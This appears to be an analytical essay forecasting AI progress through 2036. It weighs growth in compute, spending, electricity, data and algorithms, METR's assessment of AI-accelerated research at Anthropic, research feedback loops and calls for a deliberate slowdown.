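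Six AI models each started from a version that people had already improved many times, with a budget of up to $10,000 per attempt. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made the training about 1% and 1.5% faster. These gains are a sign of improvement on open-ended research, though a computer can still time the result in this contest. METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain, and two small gains are too few to fit any curve.

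## What could slow progress, and what could prolong it

Developers achieved much of the last decade's AI progress by using more computing power, money and data each year. How much AI changes by 2036 depends on how long they can keep increasing these inputs, and on how far better methods can compensate if they stop. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, estimates how fast the main inputs have grown. The last column compounds the yearly growth rates.

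| Input | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar | 1.5-fold | 58-fold |
| Investment in computing hardware | 2.5-fold | 9,500-fold |
| Computation in the largest training runs | 4-fold | 1,000,000-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3-fold | 59,000-fold |

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computation a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. After a threefold gain in a year, matching last year's result takes a third of the computation. Most of the gains come from many small changes. Some newer estimates are as high as sixfold a year. Gains from better hardware, higher spending and better algorithms multiply, so Genewein and colleagues estimate that *effective compute* grows about tenfold a year.

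Small differences in a yearly rate become large over a decade. *Slowdown After 2028* put the growth of training computation at 3.55-fold a year, which compounds to about 320,000-fold in ten years, a third of the figure in the table.

### The price of another millionfold increase

If training computation grows another millionfold by 2036 while computation per dollar improves 58-fold, the largest training run will cost about 18,000 times what it costs now. GPT-4 cost $100 million to train in 2023. If the cost of the largest run has since risen 2.5-fold a year, in line with investment, it is now about $1.6 billion, and the 2036 run would cost about $28 trillion, close to the yearly output of the United States. A single run would cost $100 billion in about 2030 and $1 trillion in late 2032. Growth in spending will therefore almost certainly slow within the decade, although it could continue for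 several more years.

Revenue has so far grown fast enough to help pay for this. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in part of 2026. None of these rates can last long. Five more years of 4.7-fold growth would raise the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI from $30.4 billion at the end of 2025 to about $70 trillion, more than twice the output of the United States.

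Electricity becomes a problem on a similar schedule. Suppose the largest training run draws 100 megawatts today, and chips' computation per unit of energy improves as fast as their computation per dollar. After three more years of the present trend, the largest run would draw about 1.9 gigawatts. Developers are already investing in sites of around a gigawatt. After ten years, the largest run would draw about 1,800 gigawatts, roughly half of the electricity the world uses now.

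Genewein and colleagues think effective compute might keep growing without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, which would multiply it by about 1,000. They also think current methods might reach their limits by then.

Data is harder to measure on a single scale, because an expert's worked solution can be more useful for training than thousands of ordinary web pages. Genewein and colleagues suggest that when public text runs short, developers may be able to replace it with data that models generate by acting in simulations and the real world. In a September 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion, Naam argued that this works best where a machine can check answers almost perfectly, as in chess, formal mathematics and parts of programming. In those fields, developers can generate unlimited examples without waiting for people or physical experiments. They can't do this where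 only experts can judge the work and judging it is slow.

The last input is research effort. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) reports that OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year. If that continued for a decade, the company would have about 110 times as many employees. It could not find that many skilled researchers, so research effort can keep growing at this rate only if AI does much of the work.

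### Falling returns without a plateau

People sometimes take falling returns as a sign that a plateau is near. Suppose that a capability score rises by the same amount, b, with every tenfold increase in resources, R:

score = a + b · log10(R)

Returns fall steeply under this formula. The first gain of b takes 9 extra units of resources (from 1 to 10), and the next takes 90. But if resources grow by a constant factor g each year, the score rises by a constant b · log10(g) each year. Tenfold annual growth adds b points a year, fourfold growth adds 0.6b, and 1.5-fold growth adds 0.18b. The score stops rising only if resources stop growing or the formula stops holding. Simple scaling laws have broken down in some cases, so the formula could fail too.

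If investment stopped growing tomorrow, hardware and algorithms would still improve. Genewein and colleagues estimate that these improvements would cut the cost of a given amount of AI work by a factor of at least four each year. If effective compute grew fourfold a year instead of tenfold, the score would rise at 60% of its present speed, so the next ten years would bring as much progress as six years do now. A look-back forecast would be too high, but it would be closer to the truth than a forecast of a plateau.

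Existing abilities would also become much cheaper. At the same fourfold rate, a job that needs $1 billion of computation today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. AI could therefore keep changing how people work for years after the best models stopped improving. The savings would be smaller if most useful work came to need larger models.

### Time horizons if computing power grows more slowly

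The 60% figure assumes that algorithms would improve just as fast without growing amounts of computing power for experiments. Whitfill and colleagues assume instead that experiments are what limits progress in algorithms. In their model, the time horizon depends on training computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency improves as developers run more experiments, but each further improvement may be harder to find. If computation for training and experiments grows steadily, the model settles into a simple rule:

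growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of computation

Both rates are logarithmic, and c is a constant. If computation grows half as fast, so does the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues tested how time horizons change with training computation in two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but use nearly the same algorithms. Time horizons rose with computation in roughly a straight line on a chart with two logarithmic axes, and ten times the computation gave a horizon about 2.8 times as long. The line flattened somewhat at the top, perhaps partly because the larger Llama models had more parameters but no more training text than the smaller ones.

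Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its spending on computing up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI would then reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, it would reach that horizon seven years later than on the old trend. The delay is longer because 80% horizons start out shorter, so more of the remaining growth comes after the slowdown. When they also allowed for the flattening at the top of the line, the delay to a one-week horizon at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven.

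If spending stopped growing altogether, computation would grow 1.5-fold a year instead of fourfold. By the same rule, the doubling time of the time horizon would lengthen from seven months to about two years. Over a decade, the horizon would grow about 32-fold instead of 145,000-fold. That would still extend a horizon of one working week to nearly eight months.

The forecast's starting point is already out of date, because the leading models reached a horizon of a working week more than a year earlier than they would have by following the seven-month trend from GPT-5. The effect of slower growth in computation is still untested, because OpenAI did not expect its own growth to slow until about 2028.

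### How reasoning training extended the trend

New methods can raise capability faster than the inputs grow, and reasoning training is the main recent example. In Ge and colleagues' two-part model, it is a second S-curve that took over from ordinary training. Reasoning training could grow so fast partly because it started small. If a developer uses 99 units of computation for ordinary training and 1 for reasoning training, increasing the reasoning part 50-fold, to 50 units, raises the total only from 100 to 149. Another 50-fold increase would take the reasoning part to 2,500 units and multiply the total by about 17. After the first increase, then, reasoning training can't grow much faster than the developer's total computation.

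*METR Time Horizons* uses this reasoning to forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. The gains made before such a slowdown would remain. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months for two years and then returns to doubling every seven months, it stays about nine times as long as it would have been on the slower trend. Progress would remain almost two years ahead of that trend.

Nobody has published a good estimate of how much more reasoning training can improve models. METR's November doubling time gives no sign that the gains are running out. Reasoning models may also help train later models, because they can write and select training data. The remaining gains may be much larger in mathematics and programming than in work whose results a computer can't check.

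### METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic

AI could also prolong progress by doing AI research. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied whether this was already happening at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's researchers had benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of staffing and training computation, and data on algorithmic efficiency. They also interviewed about 15 employees.

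METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its main published evidence is the 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration.

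The estimate depends on which models and benchmarks the analysis includes. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies, which could mean Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. According to Infobae, METR also acknowledged that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. This would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

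Toby Ord also gets 1.4, but he does so by treating Claude Mythos as a one-time jump from an unusually large training run, according to the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the benchmark scores were just the part Anthropic had allowed it to publish. He may be right, but outsiders can't check the redacted evidence, and METR reported that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

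Outside Anthropic, growth in ECI scores has sped up much less. Naam quotes Epoch AI's rule of thumb that a gain of five ECI points corresponds to one doubling of the time horizon. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months would then equal about 17 points a year, close to the 16.4 on OpenAI's internal index. Both figures are about 1.2 times Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for the best models since late 2024. Mowshowitz notes that public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, and that the case for a lasting acceleration depends on models Anthropic had not released.

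Anthropic now accepts that progress has sped up a great deal. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had also set a threshold of two years of progress in one year. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic stated in the filing for its stock market listing that it had crossed this second threshold, judging by its current pace and what it expected from its next models.

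### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, but thought other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Employees told METR that AI mostly helps human researchers and does not yet replace them. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. People answered them with little thought, and a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

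The amount of code is a more objective measure, though an indirect one. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He assumed that the newer code was as good and as concise as the old. Every standard economic model he tried then implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree. If agents write longer programs to do the same job, the estimate is too high.

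The economist Karthik Tadepalli accepts the acceleration but disputes its cause. Rodriguez reports that he checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and came away convinced. Three weeks after METR published, however, Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that AI accounted for less than half of it. He used this formula for progress in software:

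progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If AI doubles effective labour, which includes work by both people and AI, and nothing else changes, progress speeds up 1.46-fold. If Anthropic also doubles its R&D compute, the computing power used to run experiments, progress speeds up twofold, and the extra compute accounts for 45% of the effect. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers have become more productive has a strong incentive to add R&D compute, because they will have more ideas to test. METR's finding about training computation does not rule this out, since a company can run more experiments without growing its main training runs any faster.

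If Tadepalli is right, the acceleration depends on computing power that Anthropic has to keep buying, and it would weaken when spending slows. METR saw no significant limit on algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments that would stop further progress within 12 months. It was not confident in this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. Even if METR is right, its assessment covers only 12 months of a ten-year forecast.

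### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

AI that speeds up AI research produces better AI, which can speed up the research further. Naam argued in September 2026, before METR published its assessment, that this feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

A simple model makes the claim easier to test. Suppose that each unit of progress in AI leads to r further units through its effect on research. If r is below 1, each round of feedback is smaller than the last, and the total speed-up settles at:

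speed-up = 1 / (1 - r)

If r is 1 or more, progress keeps accelerating until something else limits it. Feedback that is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain this means an r of 0.1 to 0.2, which would speed up progress by only 11% to 25%.

METR's estimates imply stronger feedback. If Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone has sped it up 1.8-fold. That gives an r of 0.44, so the feedback would need to be about 2.3 times stronger to sustain itself. With Ord's estimate of 1.4 and half of the increase due to AI, r is only 0.17, and the feedback would need to be six times stronger. Naam's range therefore fits the evidence only if the sceptics are right about both the size of the acceleration and its cause. These figures are rough. They assume the feedback has already had its full effect, but a model that Anthropic finished training in October had hardly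 had time to influence research.

Research on how fast algorithms improve gives another estimate. Whitfill and colleagues cite figures for OpenAI that imply an r of about 0.64 if AI did all the research and computing power stayed fixed. The feedback would then be about 1.6 times too weak to sustain itself. This supports Naam's conclusion, but the shortfall is much smaller than he suggests.

Naam also cites the short 80% time horizon of OpenAI's models on the company's own research. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without help only 86% of the time. Fully automated research would require them to link many tasks into projects lasting weeks or months. At Anthropic, Naam notes, AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research tasks but completes none alone. This is good evidence that companies cannot yet hand over their research to AI, but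 weaker evidence against a speed-up, because METR found that most of the speed-up came from AI assisting people.

Feedback with an r below 1 can still make progress faster in the next decade than in the last. With an r of 0.44, ten years would bring as much progress as 18 years without feedback. Naam expects very rapid progress compared with almost any other technology. If r rose above 1, growth would become *hyperbolic*, meaning that the growth rate would keep rising with capability. In theory, such growth becomes infinite at a finite date. Genewein and colleagues point out that in natural systems friction normally slows it long before then, which again produces an S-shaped curve. Nobody knows at what level of capability AI progress would slow in this way.

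### A decision to slow down

Developers or governments could also choose to slow progress. A curve fitted to past models contains no information about such a choice, just as the growth of solar power before 2025 contained none about China's pricing reform.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September 2026 urging AI developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures could catch up (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a voluntary slowdown, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Donald Trump opposed it.

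Progress at Anthropic had not visibly slowed by the end of October. METR's assessment covered the weeks before and after the essay, and the company completed a new internal model during September and October. A company that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in METR's report partly because the details could help other developers go faster. He also mentioned a "commitment to pacing the frontier", under which outside evaluators will work inside the company.

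The effect of a slowdown would depend on what developers restricted. Tadepalli favours rules that limit R&D compute. In his formula, halving R&D compute reduces the speed of progress by 27% if AI and human labour stay the same. A complete one-year pause would leave the time horizon about a tenth as long as the trend predicts, assuming METR's latest doubling time. If progress then resumed at its old speed, the curve would have flattened for a year without having reached a ceiling. Progress could catch up with the trend if chips and untested ideas had accumulated during the pause.

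If developers kept training stronger models but stopped releasing them, the benchmark scores of public models would level off while AI continued to improve. Anthropic already had three internal models stronger than any available to the public when METR did its assessment. A forecaster who follows only public models could mistake such a plateau for the top of an S-curve.
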